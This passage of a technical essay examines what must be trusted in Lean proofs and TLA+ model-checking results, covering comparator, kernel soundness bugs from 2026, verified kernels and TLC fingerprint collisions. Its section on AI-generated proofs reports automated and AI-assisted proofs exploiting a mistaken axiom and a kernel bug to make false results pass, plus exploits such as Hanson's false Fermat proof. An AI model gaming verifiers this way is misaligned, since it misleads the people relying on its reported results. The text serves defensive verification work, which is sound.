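`bv_decide` also relies on compiled code to verify the SAT solver's certificate. According to Lean's manual, this is generally trustworthy because the code is fixed and its developers have vetted it. Trusting this code seems reasonable for a proof about 64-bit arithmetic, provided the reader knows the proof depends on it.

*Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026), a paper about finite fields, shows how to disclose what a proof's readers must trust. Its proof relies on 25 checking programs that run outside the kernel through a mechanism other than `native_decide`. The paper lists these programs along with everything else that must be trusted, including two earlier results it assumes as axioms and the four short definitions in the main theorem. Python programs supplied some of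 the data, such as factorisations, but they don't have to be trusted because Lean checks their output.

### The official checks

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, each stricter than the one before. This table gives the first one that catches each of several faults:

| Fault | First check that catches it |
|---|---|
| The proof of the theorem is unfinished. | editor marks |
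| A lemma that the proof uses contains `sorry`. | printed axioms |
| The proof relies on a wrong result from compiled code. | printed axioms |
| A tactic recorded a theorem without sending it to the kernel. | `lean4checker` |
| Code that ran during the build created malformed data. | `comparator` |
| The file redefines `+` or `≤`. | `comparator` |
| Lean's kernel has a bug. | `comparator`, if it also uses a kernel without the bug |
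| The reference statement is wrong. | none |

Two blue ticks beside a theorem in the editor mean that the kernel has accepted a proof based on the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. A build that finishes without errors or warnings gives the same assurance. Neither shows which axioms the proof used.

The command `#print axioms isort_correct` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. If `ins_ordered` contains `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. For the Trail of Bits proof, the list included `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. Any axiom beyond the three standard ones needs an explanation, and its name is not enough to show that it is safe. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, the documentation of a checking service, warns that an attacker could give a malicious axiom a name that looks like one from `native_decide`. I would normally stop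 after this check for a proof I had written myself.

Lean produces the list of axioms in the same process that ran the tactics, and tactics can do more than construct terms. A tactic could add a theorem to Lean's records without having the kernel check it. The tool `lean4checker` guards against this by having the kernel recheck every finished proof in Lean's stored files. This also catches errors in Lean's bookkeeping, for example when it checks several proofs in parallel. But the tool assumes that the stored files are well formed. Building a project also runs whatever code it contains, and malicious code could take over the computer before any check begins.

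*SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) demonstrated an attack that `lean4checker` misses. Code in Hanson's file created a "natural number" that no ordinary Lean program could produce. The kernel's built-in arithmetic gave contradictory answers about it, so Lean accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with `propext` as the only axiom. SafeVerify, a community tool for checking untrusted proofs, also accepted the proof until its developer fixed the tool a few hours later. In the same discussion, Henrik Böving, who works on Lean, explained that everyday Lean is faster because it is designed for users who mean well. The kernel doesn't check whether the data it receives was built in the normal way.

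`comparator` rejected Hanson's proof. It is a tool of the kind that Rute proposed. The user writes the trusted reference statement, called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool then proceeds as follows:

1. It builds the challenge and the submitted solution in a sandbox, which restricts what their code can do to the computer.
2. It exports both as text.
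3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses only axioms that the user has permitted.
5. It sends the solution's proofs through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, an external kernel written in Rust.

Hanson's attack failed because the export wrote his impossible number as an ordinary number, and the proof was wrong for that number. The third step catches a redefined `≤` because the challenge uses the normal `≤`.

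The result still depends on the logic, the challenge file, the sandbox, `comparator` itself and at least one of the kernels. Building the untrusted solution on the same computer beforehand is unsafe, because its code could alter the challenge file.

For software, people often want someone else to supply the program as well as the proof. The challenge then leaves both open:

```lean
def mySort : List Nat → List Nat := sorry

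theorem mySort_correct : Correct mySort := sorry
```

`comparator` accepts any function of the right type with a valid proof. This works well here because `Correct` determines the output for every list. If the challenge required a compressor and a round-trip theorem, a compressor that returns its input unchanged would pass. The tool's documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a challenge leaves a definition open.

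None of the four checks covers substitutions that apply only in compiled code. Someone could submit a correct `mySort` with an instruction for the compiler to run a different function in its place, and the theorem about `mySort` would still be true. In a small example from Carneiro's 2023 discussion, a constant is 0 by definition but 6 when the program runs. The program uses this constant as an index into an array of three elements. The proof that the index is within the array is valid because the constant is defined as 0, but the running program reads position 6, which is past the end. Anyone who plans to run a submitted program should search its source for such instructions.

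### Why AI-generated proofs count as malicious

Lean's manual calls a proof attempt honest if it aims to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and malicious if it deliberately tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious and recommends always using `comparator` where malice is possible.

This makes sense even if the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Rute's concern about learning by trial and error applies to any trick that is easier to find than a real proof, and even simple automation can find one. In 2023 Lean's developers added an axiom to mark proofs that trust the compiler, but mistakenly first stated it as `False`. About five hours later, Carneiro remarked that "the robots" had apparently discovered how effective it was. In July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous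 problem about whole numbers, exploited a bug in the kernel itself, according to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*.

Careful human review would justify treating a proof as honest, but AI-written proofs are often far too long to review this way. With `comparator`, the user only has to read the challenge and the definitions it uses.

In the discussion of Hanson's attack, Vlad Tsyrklevich asked why anyone other than AI companies should care about rigged proofs. He was more worried that reading a Lean proof interactively runs its code, which could install a backdoor on his computer. `comparator` runs that code in a sandbox, but someone who opens the file in an editor has no such protection by default. Both risks matter for software, because anyone who adopts a verified library from a stranger relies on its theorems and runs its code.

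## Bugs in Lean's proof checker and the use of several checkers

Every check on a Lean proof, including `comparator`, ends with a kernel accepting or rejecting it. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during that version's history. But between July 22 and August 21, 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for eight faults that could make Lean 4 accept a false theorem. Language models helped find all eight.

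### A stray assumption

Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.32.1, a malicious metaprogram could exploit the fault to make the kernel accept a proof of `False`. A metaprogram is code that constructs terms or definitions while Lean processes a file, as tactics do.

The kernel checked that definitions and theorems did not use a local name outside the function that introduces it, but it failed to check opaque declarations, whose values are hidden from proofs. In `fun hp => hp`, for example, the local name `hp` stands for a proof that the caller will supply, so it has no meaning outside the function.

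The metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, where there were already more direct ways to get a false proof accepted. `comparator` was safe because it checks an exported copy of the proof.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The next bug remained after the export. It was discovered through the Collatz conjecture, which is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

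On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a disproof he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it. Nanoda, by Chris Bailey, is the main external kernel for Lean. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan, who had earlier attacked lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it as issue 14576. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026), the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

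The kernel had failed to check part of certain type definitions. This harmless example has the same shape:

```lean
inductive Tagged (n : Nat) (T : Type) where
  | mk : T → Tagged n T

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 7 Tree → Tree
```

An element of `Tagged n T` is an element of `T` in a wrapper labelled with the number n. The label is a phantom parameter, meaning no constructor stores it. `Tree` is a nested inductive type because its definition mentions `Tree` inside another inductive type, `Tagged`.

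To process `Tree`, the kernel replaces `Tagged 7 Tree` with a temporary type whose constructor takes a `Tree`. The 7 does not appear in the temporary type, so the kernel never checked it. This is harmless here because 7 is a natural number. But a metaprogram could replace the 7 with a term that violates Lean's typing rules, and then use it to construct a proof of `False`. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake and not a flaw in Lean's theory, since the rules require the check that the kernel left out.

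Nanoda did check that position, but it had an unrelated fault. Lean's core language has terms called projections, which extract a field from a structure, such as the first component of a pair. Each projection names the type of the structure, and the old version of nanoda did not check that this name was correct. The disproof used a single term to exploit both faults. Lean's kernel never inspected the term, and nanoda inspected it but wrongly accepted it.

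Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the language model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

### The search with OpenAI's models

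Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search for more faults, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. The first round led to six fixes. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 classify three of the six faults as soundness bugs and one as a possible soundness bug. Only one could also let a false proof past `comparator`, and only if the user had not added an external kernel. Nanoda caught all six faults.

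Selsam later reported three more ways to prove `False`, which the developers fixed on August 21. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.33.1 explain how each worked.

One bug came from a shortcut in the kernel's test for whether two terms are equal by calculation, as 2 + 2 and 4 are. The test never treats different terms as equal, but it misses some equal pairs, so it might confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. To save time, the kernel grouped terms it had found equal and treated any two terms in the same group as equal. Its answer about a and c therefore depended on whether it had already compared both with b. Although every "equal" answer was correct, a crafted input used the changing answers to produce a recursor (the function Lean uses for recursion on an inductive type) whose type did not match its rule for calculation. An OpenAI agent wrote two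 exploits for this bug, and nanoda caught both.

Another bug involved extracting data from proofs. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so a proof that some even number exists is the same whether it is based on 2 or on 4. If one could extract the number from the proof, 2 would equal 4. The kernel forbids this, but to do so it must determine which types are statements. When it could not simplify a term far enough to tell, it treated the term as a non-statement when it should have rejected the term. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof.

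The last fault was in Lean's runtime, which counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none are left. The counter had 32 bits, so a few billion references could overflow it, and the runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could use this to prove `False`. Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime, such as nanoda, were unaffected.

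These are all eight faults:

| What went wrong | Fixed in | Effect on nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| The value of an opaque declaration could contain a stray assumption. | 4.32.1 | none, because the attack does not survive export |
| The kernel did not check phantom parameters in nested types. | 4.32.2 | fooled only through a second fault in an old version |
| The module system had a soundness fault. | 4.33.0 | caught it |
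| The kernel failed to recognise some types that can turn out to be statements. | 4.33.0 | caught it |
| A user's name could clash with one the kernel generates for nested types. | 4.33.0 | caught it |
| The result of an equality test depended on earlier tests. | 4.33.1 | caught it |
| The kernel allowed data to be extracted from some proofs. | 4.33.1 | fooled |
| A reference counter could overflow. | 4.33.1 | none |

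The developers also replaced an old version of GMP, the library for large integers, in the official Linux releases. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can produce wrong results in rare cases. The developers also added checks to guard against undiscovered faults. For example, the kernel now type-checks the recursors it generates.

### Were honest proofs affected?

There is no sign that any were. In the Collatz case, the elaborator checks the argument that the kernel ignored, so a file with an ill-typed label in place of the 7 would normally produce an error. An attacker therefore had to bypass the elaborator and send the definition directly to the kernel. The Lean (2026) notes for version 4.34.0 state that the three faults fixed on August 21 also require a deliberately constructed input. These faults matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, but not to people who only process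 their own code.

Rechecking old proofs with the corrected kernel gives more direct evidence. The Lean Kernel Arena, a website that tests Lean kernels against each other, includes Mathlib among its tests, and the version 4.35 kernel accepts all of it. The theorems in that copy of Mathlib therefore do not depend on any of the eight faults. Someone who proved `isort_correct` in an ordinary file in June has no particular reason to worry, and can recheck the proof with the corrected kernel in seconds.

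### The argument for several kernels

The usual defence against kernel bugs is to check a proof with more than one kernel. Lean's developers argued in their June slides that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. The idea is that a finished proof can be moved to another program, and separately written programs make different mistakes, so a false proof would have to pass all of their checks.

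The summer's events support the claim that proofs are portable. Lean can export a proof as text that any other kernel can read. Nanoda could read the Collatz disproof, and would have rejected it if Kumar had used the current version. Exporting a proof is also enough to defeat some attacks, including Hanson's false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Different kernels can share the same mistake. In the Collatz case, nanoda had the check that Lean's kernel lacked, but lean4lean, a kernel that Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for inductive types is a port of the official code. *Lean Kernel Arena's Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation" for this reason.

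Even separately written kernels can have the same bug. The fault that allowed data to be extracted from proofs was also in nanoda, which was written independently, while Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, a port of Lean's own kernel, did not have it. Two programmers who implement the same complicated rule can easily overlook the same rare case. Kernels can also share a fault through a common library, such as an old version of GMP.

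Requiring several kernels to accept a proof gives less protection than it seems to. If two kernels each accepted one in a thousand faulty proofs, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would accept only one in a million random faulty proofs. But an attacker doesn't submit random proofs, and neither does a language model that keeps trying until both kernels accept. The Collatz disproof succeeded by combining two unrelated faults in one term. Any part of a term that one kernel fails to check can contain something the other wrongly accepts.

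De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs. He adds that users need current versions of both kernels. This seems right to me, since each additional kernel removes some attacks and an attacker has to find a fault in every kernel at the same time. The online version of `comparator` now runs nanoda by default, and its developers pick up changes to nanoda every day.

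Breitner listed five checkers in the arena in February 2026. By late November it had 36 entries, some of them variants of each other, including one written in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The arena runs each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones, and 30 unusual cases in which either answer is acceptable.

Nine of the 36 entries wrongly accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of them accepted the same one. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs. This is only partly reassuring, because the suite includes tests for the bugs of July and August, which the developers of these kernels already knew about. The suite can show that a kernel no longer has an old bug, but it doesn't include new attacks.

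Requiring several kernels to agree also produces false alarms. Lean4lean rejected seven of the valid proofs, including a large one called `navier-stokes-euler`. When kernels disagree, the user has to find out which one is wrong.

### Paulson's objection to stored proofs

Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants since the 1980s, thinks independent rechecking solves the wrong problem. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, published two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026) argues that a proof assistant does not need to store proofs at all.

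He favours the design that Robin Milner devised half a century ago for a system called LCF. In an LCF system, theorems have their own type in the programming language, often called `thm`, and only the kernel's functions can create elements of it. One such function might take the theorem "p implies q" and the theorem "p" and return the theorem "q". Other code can call these functions in any order, but it can't create a theorem without them. The system can discard the steps of a proof once it has the theorem. Isabelle and HOL Light follow this design.

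Paulson compares stored proofs to a spare car towed everywhere in case of a breakdown. They take up a lot of space, and the exported text of Mathlib in the arena alone is 5.9 gigabytes. He also knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed, and the independent checker nanoda had just failed to catch one.

This second point became weaker on August 1, when de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the faults from the first round of OpenAI's search. But in those cases researchers were already attacking Lean's kernel and knew that the proofs were false. The evidence would be stronger if an external kernel had exposed a false proof that people believed.

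Paulson's criticism of what Lean's kernel contains is harder to answer. The kernel has nested inductive types built in, so a mistake in their implementation can produce a contradiction. In set theory or in simple type theory, the logic that HOL Light uses, one can construct such types from a few basic axioms. For example, one can define lists as the smallest set that contains the empty list and is closed under adding an element to the front. This takes a lot of work, but the construction lies outside the kernel, so an error in it would make a proof fail and could not lead to a proof of `False`.

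The bugs fit this criticism well. Two of the eight directly concerned nested types, and the OpenAI agent exploited a third through a recursor. Rocq, whose type theory is similar to Lean's, has a comparable history. According to Paulson, several of its soundness bugs came from pattern matching and recursive functions in the kernel. Carneiro writes that regular news of such bugs was one reason Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel and several external checkers. Lean avoided some of Rocq's problems by using recursors instead of general recursive definitions in its core language, but its handling of nested types was complicated enough to cause other problems.

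Still, storing proofs and having a large kernel are separate choices, because a system could store proofs in a logic with very few rules. Paulson says he is not sure why type theories like Lean's do not derive recursion from something simpler.

De Moura defends stored proofs, which he calls proof terms, because the kernel can check them without running any of the code that produced them. He argues that the kernel must reject bad terms on its own, in a separate process, whatever produced them. After the Collatz disproof, some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such an attack. De Moura replies that this would not help, since an attacker could also edit Lean's stored files or change the computer's memory.

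A system that has discarded the steps of a proof can recheck it only by rerunning the original proof script. This is fine for people who write their own proofs. But rechecking a proof from a stranger or a language model then means running untrusted code next to the kernel, and the protection of `thm` depends on that code being unable to bypass the programming language's rules. Storing proofs therefore seems worthwhile for checking other people's work, and Paulson's argument is a good reason to simplify the kernel that checks them.

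Paulson mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle, which is itself an LCF system, and recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. He recommends Candle most strongly, a version of HOL Light that comes with a proof of its own correctness.

### Kernels with a correctness proof

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes `lake check`, a new command in Lean 4.35 that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels called con-leche and con-ron. Another copy of the official kernel uses a memory allocator that stops the program when memory becomes corrupted, instead of letting it silently give a wrong answer. `lake check` does not compare the theorem with a trusted statement, so `comparator` is still necessary when someone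 else wrote the file.

Con-leche is the first kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Breitner. The proof uses Carneiro's reading of types as sets to show that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, there are sets that fit all of them. Con-leche therefore cannot accept a proof of `False`. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof anywhere in the checking algorithm.

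It does not cover Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a running program. The overflowing reference counter was a fault of exactly this kind. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. A fault in Lean's runtime could still affect con-leche, but the Rust compiler and its libraries are very unlikely to have the same one. The two kernels rely on different things:

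| | con-leche | con-ron |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Lean | Rust |
| What the proof establishes | Everything it accepts has a model in set theory. | It refines con-leche's checking algorithm. |
| What the proof assumes | The set theory is consistent, and the kernel that checked the proof made no mistake. | The same, and that Aeneas translated the Rust code correctly. |
| What must work when it runs | Lean's compiler, runtime and large-integer library | the Rust compiler and libraries |

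Both checkers also depend on the hardware and on the consistency theorem being the right one to prove. Running both protects against a fault in either language's compiler, but if the checking algorithm had a flaw that the proof missed, con-ron would have it too.

The proofs do not make the kernels slow. In the arena, con-leche checks Mathlib with about half as many instructions as the official kernel, and with eight threads it finishes in about 100 seconds. Neither kernel gives a wrong answer on any of the arena's tests, but each declines nine of them, including the large project `cedar`.

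### Is it circular to check Lean with Lean?

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent, so that proof could be wrong if the official kernel is unsound. The argument is not circular, because the theorem is about con-leche rather than the official kernel, and the evidence for con-leche does not come only from con-leche. Relying on a kernel to check the proof of its own consistency would be circular, since a kernel that accepted everything would accept that proof too.

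The theorem is about a program other than the official kernel, so it requires only that the kernel made no mistake on this one proof, rather than on every proof. All the known faults needed inputs that ordinary files do not produce. However, a language model wrote the proof, which is a reason for extra suspicion. It helps that con-leche's Lean code is also a test case in the arena, where nanoda and lean4lean accept it, because a mistake would have to get past all three kernels.

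The proof about con-leche also does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because it assumes the consistency of a set theory, which Lean cannot prove. Con-leche therefore offers no reassurance to someone who doubts that set theory. But most people who worry about kernel bugs have programming mistakes in mind, and the proof does address those.

De Moura expects a correctness proof for lean4lean within a few months of his October post. In August, that proof did not yet cover inductive types, and he thinks that completing it would have exposed the Collatz bug. Lean4lean follows the official C++ code very closely, so it is a poor independent check on that code, but a proof about it would reveal a lot about the official algorithm. Arthur Adjedj is reworking the official kernel and designing simpler ones. Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and repairs its proof, so a change that introduced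 a soundness hole would probably break the proof.

### Libraries of more than ten million lines

External kernels currently read a text export of the entire project and check it from the beginning. This is manageable for Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines, but AI-written projects are already much larger. De Moura lists Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at over 13 million lines and a proof of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture at over 50 million, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion.

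The arena's figures for Mathlib give a rough idea of what this means. The first row of this table contains the measurements for the official kernel, and the other rows assume that everything grows in proportion to the number of lines:

| Lines of Lean | Text export | Processor time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million (Mathlib) | 5.9 GB | 34 minutes | 10 GB |
| 13 million | 31 GB | 3 hours | 50 GB |
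| 50 million | 120 GB | 11 hours | 200 GB |
| 1 billion | 2.4 TB | 9 days | 4 TB |

Real projects will differ, since some lines are much harder to check than others. Memory is probably a bigger problem than time. The fastest kernel in the arena checks Mathlib in about a minute, and kernels can use several threads. Memory use is harder to reduce, and few users have a computer with hundreds of gigabytes of memory. Repeating the whole check after every small edit would also be wasteful, and people tend to skip checks they find too slow.

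Lean's developers are working on a more compact binary format for exports and on incremental checking, in which an external kernel checks only what has changed. For a project that builds on Mathlib, the kernel could then skip the parts of Mathlib that an earlier run accepted, but the project's users would also have to trust the record of that run.

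## What must be trusted in a TLA+ result

Lean exports proofs as text, so external kernels can recheck them. When TLC finds no error in the spinlock, it prints a message saying so, with some statistics, but exports no proof, so anyone who relies on the result must trust all of TLC.

A failure is much easier to check. For the faulty lock, TLC prints a behaviour with seven states. A reader can confirm by hand that the first state satisfies `Init`, that each step satisfies `Next`, and that two threads are locked at the end. This check would expose a wrong behaviour caused by a bug in TLC. Software can also check TLC's counterexamples. ProB, a tool for the specification language B, translates B into TLA+ so that TLC can do the search. It then double-checks TLC's counterexamples and replays them, according to ProB's *TLC*.

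In principle, a pass could have a certificate too. The table of 14 states for two threads is one. To check it, we confirm that it contains the initial state and every successor of every state in it, and that no state in it has two threads locked. The set of reachable states is therefore an inductive invariant. For ten threads the table would have 255,878 entries, and checking it would take about as much work as the search. TLC also keeps only the fingerprints of the states, not the full table. The handwritten invariant `Inv` can serve as the certificate instead, and it takes only a few lines and covers any number of threads.

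### Fingerprint collisions

If a new state has the same 64-bit fingerprint as an old one, TLC discards it and never explores the states that follow from it.

A set of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If fingerprints behave like random 64-bit numbers, the two states in each pair share a fingerprint with probability 1/2^64, so the expected number of colliding pairs is about n²/2^65. When this number is small, it is also roughly the probability of at least one collision.

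| States | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| 255,878 (spinlock, 10 threads) | 0.000000002 |
| 86,093,441 (spinlock, 15 threads) | 0.0002 |
| 1 billion | 0.027 |
| 26.7 billion (spinlock, 20 threads) | 19 |

The risk of a collision is about two in a billion for ten threads and 2.7% for a billion states. With twenty threads, collisions are practically certain.

The risk of missing a particular bug is far smaller, because a collision hides only one state and whatever is reachable only through it. If a bug shows up in a behaviour with k states, TLC can miss it only if at least one of those states shares a fingerprint with another of the n reachable states, which has a probability of at most about k × n/2^64. One of the consensus bugs in Microsoft's CCF appeared in a behaviour with 34 states. With a billion reachable states, the bound for a behaviour of that length is about two in a billion.

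TLC prints its own estimate of the collision probability after each run. In *Fingerprint collision probability?* (McCauliff, 2019), a mailing list thread, the TLC developer Markus Kuppe gives the formula as d × (g − d)/2^64, where d is the number of distinct states and g is the number of states generated, including repeats. TLC discarded g − d states as already seen, and the formula treats each one as a new state that might have been discarded by accident. With ten threads, every state of the spinlock has ten successors, so g is 2,558,781 and the estimate is about 3 in 100 million. This is 18 times the figure in the table, because nearly all the discarded states were repeats.

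The formula also assumes random fingerprints, so TLC prints a second estimate based on the two closest fingerprints it produced. A near miss suggests that a collision was likely. These numbers can alarm new users. In *Fingerprint Collision*, Sayyad Abdi (2019) asked about a red box showing a calculated probability of 3.8E-7, or about one in 2.6 million, and a lower observed probability of 3.9E-8.

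To lower the risk, Kuppe advises running TLC again with a different fingerprint function, which the `-fp` option selects. Two states that collide under one function are very unlikely to collide under another. For a billion states, the probability that both runs have a collision somewhere is about 0.07%, and a bug would be missed only if the collisions in both runs hid it. If the two runs report different numbers of distinct states, at least one of them missed some. According to the release notes, tlaplus' *The Clarke release*, TLC has picked the function at random for each run since version 1.6.0, so repeating a check gives some extra assurance.

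### Settings that weaken a pass

TLC can work correctly and still pass a faulty design because of how the user configured it. The simplest case is when the constants are too small. For example, the spinlock with the congestion rule passes with three threads but fails with four.

State constraints, which users add to keep the search finite, can also hide errors. TLC tests the invariant in a state that violates the constraint, but does not explore the states after it. For liveness properties, the effect is worse than a search that stops early. Consider a counter that starts at 0 and must keep going up by 2:

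```tla
Count == /\ n = 0
         /\ [][n' = n + 2]_n
         /\ WF_n(n' = n + 2)
```

The property `<>(n = 1)`, that the counter n is eventually 1, is false. If the user adds the constraint n ≤ 10, the only infinite behaviours left are those in which the counter stops and stutters forever. All of them violate the fairness condition, which requires the counter to keep going. TLC checks the property only in fair behaviours, and none are left, so it finds no violation. A ticket lock whose numbers grow forever would need a constraint of this kind. Since version 1.7.0, TLC has displayed a warning when a user combines constraints with liveness checking.

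Symmetry reduction, the option that counts equivalent states as one, causes a different problem for liveness. It is harmless for mutual exclusion, which doesn't depend on which thread holds the lock, but starvation means that one particular thread waits forever. If B gets the lock and A starts spinning, TLC can treat the system as back where it started, although the two threads have swapped places. It can then miss a real violation or report a false one. *Symmetry and Liveness* (2015) quotes the manual of PlusCal, a language that translates into TLA+, which advises against using symmetry reduction to check liveness because it is hard to tell whether the results are correct. Lamport posted an answer in that thread, then deleted it and wrote that much of it had been wrong.

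Users can also switch off deadlock checking, often with good reason, because TLC otherwise reports an error when an algorithm that is supposed to finish reaches its final state, which has no successors. But without the check, TLC passes even the lock with the mistyped "trying", which no thread can ever take.

Some configurations don't name any property to check. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) collected 403 specifications with working configurations from public repositories. In 112 of them, the configuration names only the specification, so a pass shows little more than that TLC can run it. TLC's coverage statistics help with several of these problems by showing how often each part of an action produced a new state. A zero means either that the specification has a mistake or that the model is too small to reach that part.

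### Faults in TLC itself

TLC is a large Java program, and its developers have documented several faults that led to wrong verdicts. *Important TLC Bugfix* (Kuppe, 2023) describes the most serious one, which had been present since the first version, as rare but severe. It could make TLC compute the wrong initial states or the wrong successors of a state, and so miss some reachable states. Version 1.7.3 fixed it. Users could check whether it had affected them by turning off the responsible optimisation and comparing state counts. An earlier warning, *TLA+ Toolbox 1.5.5 release*, describes a bug with the same effects.

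Other faults in TLC came from running several worker threads at once. Until version 1.7.0, a race condition could cause incomplete searches or bogus counterexamples.

TLC runs Java code in place of some standard TLA+ definitions, much as Lean's compiler replaces some library functions with faster versions. In both tools, the replacement can disagree with the original definition. For example, a bag in TLA+ is a collection that can contain an element more than once, and `BagUnion` combines all the bags in a set. The set `{b, b}` is the same as `{b}`, so `BagUnion({b, b})` should be `b`. According to the tlaplus notes, TLC counted every element of `b` twice in this case until version 1.5.7.

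Many of the known faults concern liveness checking, which uses a more complicated algorithm. Lamport (2024) reports in *News* that until May 2015, TLC could skip liveness checking without any error message if it was given a large number of separate liveness properties. For many years, TLC also exited normally if it ran out of memory during a liveness check. It printed an error message, but Lamport (2020) warned in *TLC Liveness Checking Error-Reporting Bug* that a script that checked only the exit code would have counted the run as a success.

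Faults in TLC's liveness checking can also produce false alarms. Snir (2023), in *Does TLC handle `<>` and `~[]~` differently?*, checked a property written in three equivalent ways, and two passed while one failed. The property was roughly that after reaching b, the system either gets to a or stays among c1 and c2 forever and keeps returning to c2. TLC's reported violation alternates between c1 and c2 forever, which the property allows. Helwer (2024), in *Why does this liveness property not work?*, found a liveness error that an older release did not report and traced it to a change made in August 2021.

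Federico Ponzi found a fault in how TLC checks temporal properties with more than one worker. Kuppe (2024), in *Possible TLC soundness bug when checking temporal properties*, wrote that the fault had existed since at least 2009 but that users were very unlikely to encounter it, and advised using a single worker until a fix was ready. Lamport pointed out that one of the reported counterexamples actually satisfied the property, and suspected that TLC should have refused to check a property of that form. Reading the counterexample was enough to expose this false alarm, but TLC prints no counterexample to inspect when it wrongly passes a property.

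Testing gives some evidence that such faults are now uncommon. *TLA+ Validation Test Suite Now Available* (Kuppe, 2025) announced a suite that Dmitry Kulagin had written at NVIDIA, which needed to qualify TLC under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars. The suite generates small specifications that combine pairs of language features, and compares TLC's results on each one and on an equivalent specification. It also runs TLC with and without symmetry reduction, with one worker and with two, and with too little memory. For version 1.7.4, the *Test Specification and Execution Report* lists 36,395 tests, of which 36,305 passed. The developers have an explanation for each of the 90 failures. Comparing equivalent specifications would miss a fault that affects both equally, but the suite also compares TLC with Apalache, which is less likely to have the same fault.

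### Apalache and TLAPS

Apalache's results depend on its translation of TLA+ into logical formulas and on Z3. If Z3 finds a violation, the user gets states to check, as with TLC. If it finds none, the user has to trust that the formula described the specification correctly and that Z3 didn't miss any values that satisfy it. Apalache's *Known issues* lists a fault that could cause versions up to 0.15 to miss real deadlocks. It also describes the tool's typing rules for records as unsound. In its example, a record has more fields than its declared type, so Apalache may be unable to check the specification.

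TLAPS is closer to Lean because its user writes a proof, but no single small program checks the whole proof. A mistake in how the proof manager produces or translates the proof obligations could make TLAPS accept a false theorem, for example by leaving out an obligation or adding an assumption the user never made.

The provers differ in how much trust they require. Isabelle has a small LCF-style kernel. Zenon can write out its proofs for Isabelle to check, and *Verifying Safety Properties With the TLA Proof System* calls it the only back end that could do so when the paper was written. SMT solvers like Z3 returned only an answer, with no proof to check, which the developers hoped to change. TLAPS now tries Z3 first by default, so most obligations in an ordinary proof never reach Isabelle. A user who wants more assurance can select Zenon and have Isabelle check its proofs, but may then have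 to split harder obligations into smaller ones. The last line of the spinlock proof also needs LS4, a separate prover for temporal logic.

TLAPS has had soundness bugs too. In *TLAPS release 1.4.4*, Doligez announced fixes for "a few soundness bugs", and the project's notes for version 1.4.5, from February 2020, also mention some. Neither source describes the bugs, so someone with an older proof has to rerun it to find out whether it was affected.

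Checking a result with a second tool can reveal a problem in either tool. *Apalache found counter-example for invariant that was claimed proved via TLC→TLAPS* (Cao, 2025) concerns an invariant that earlier work was said to have proved inductive with TLAPS. Apalache found a step from a state that satisfies the invariant to one that doesn't. The first state is unreachable, but the conflict remains because an inductive invariant must still hold after every step from any state that satisfies it. Either one of the tools was wrong, the proof was incomplete, or the tools checked different statements or used different assumptions. Evaluating the invariant and the next-state relation on Apalache's two states would show whether the counterexample is genuine, without trusting either tool.

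### Comparison with a small kernel

| Result | What has to work | What another program can recheck |
|---|---|---|
| TLC finds a violation | very little | the printed behaviour |
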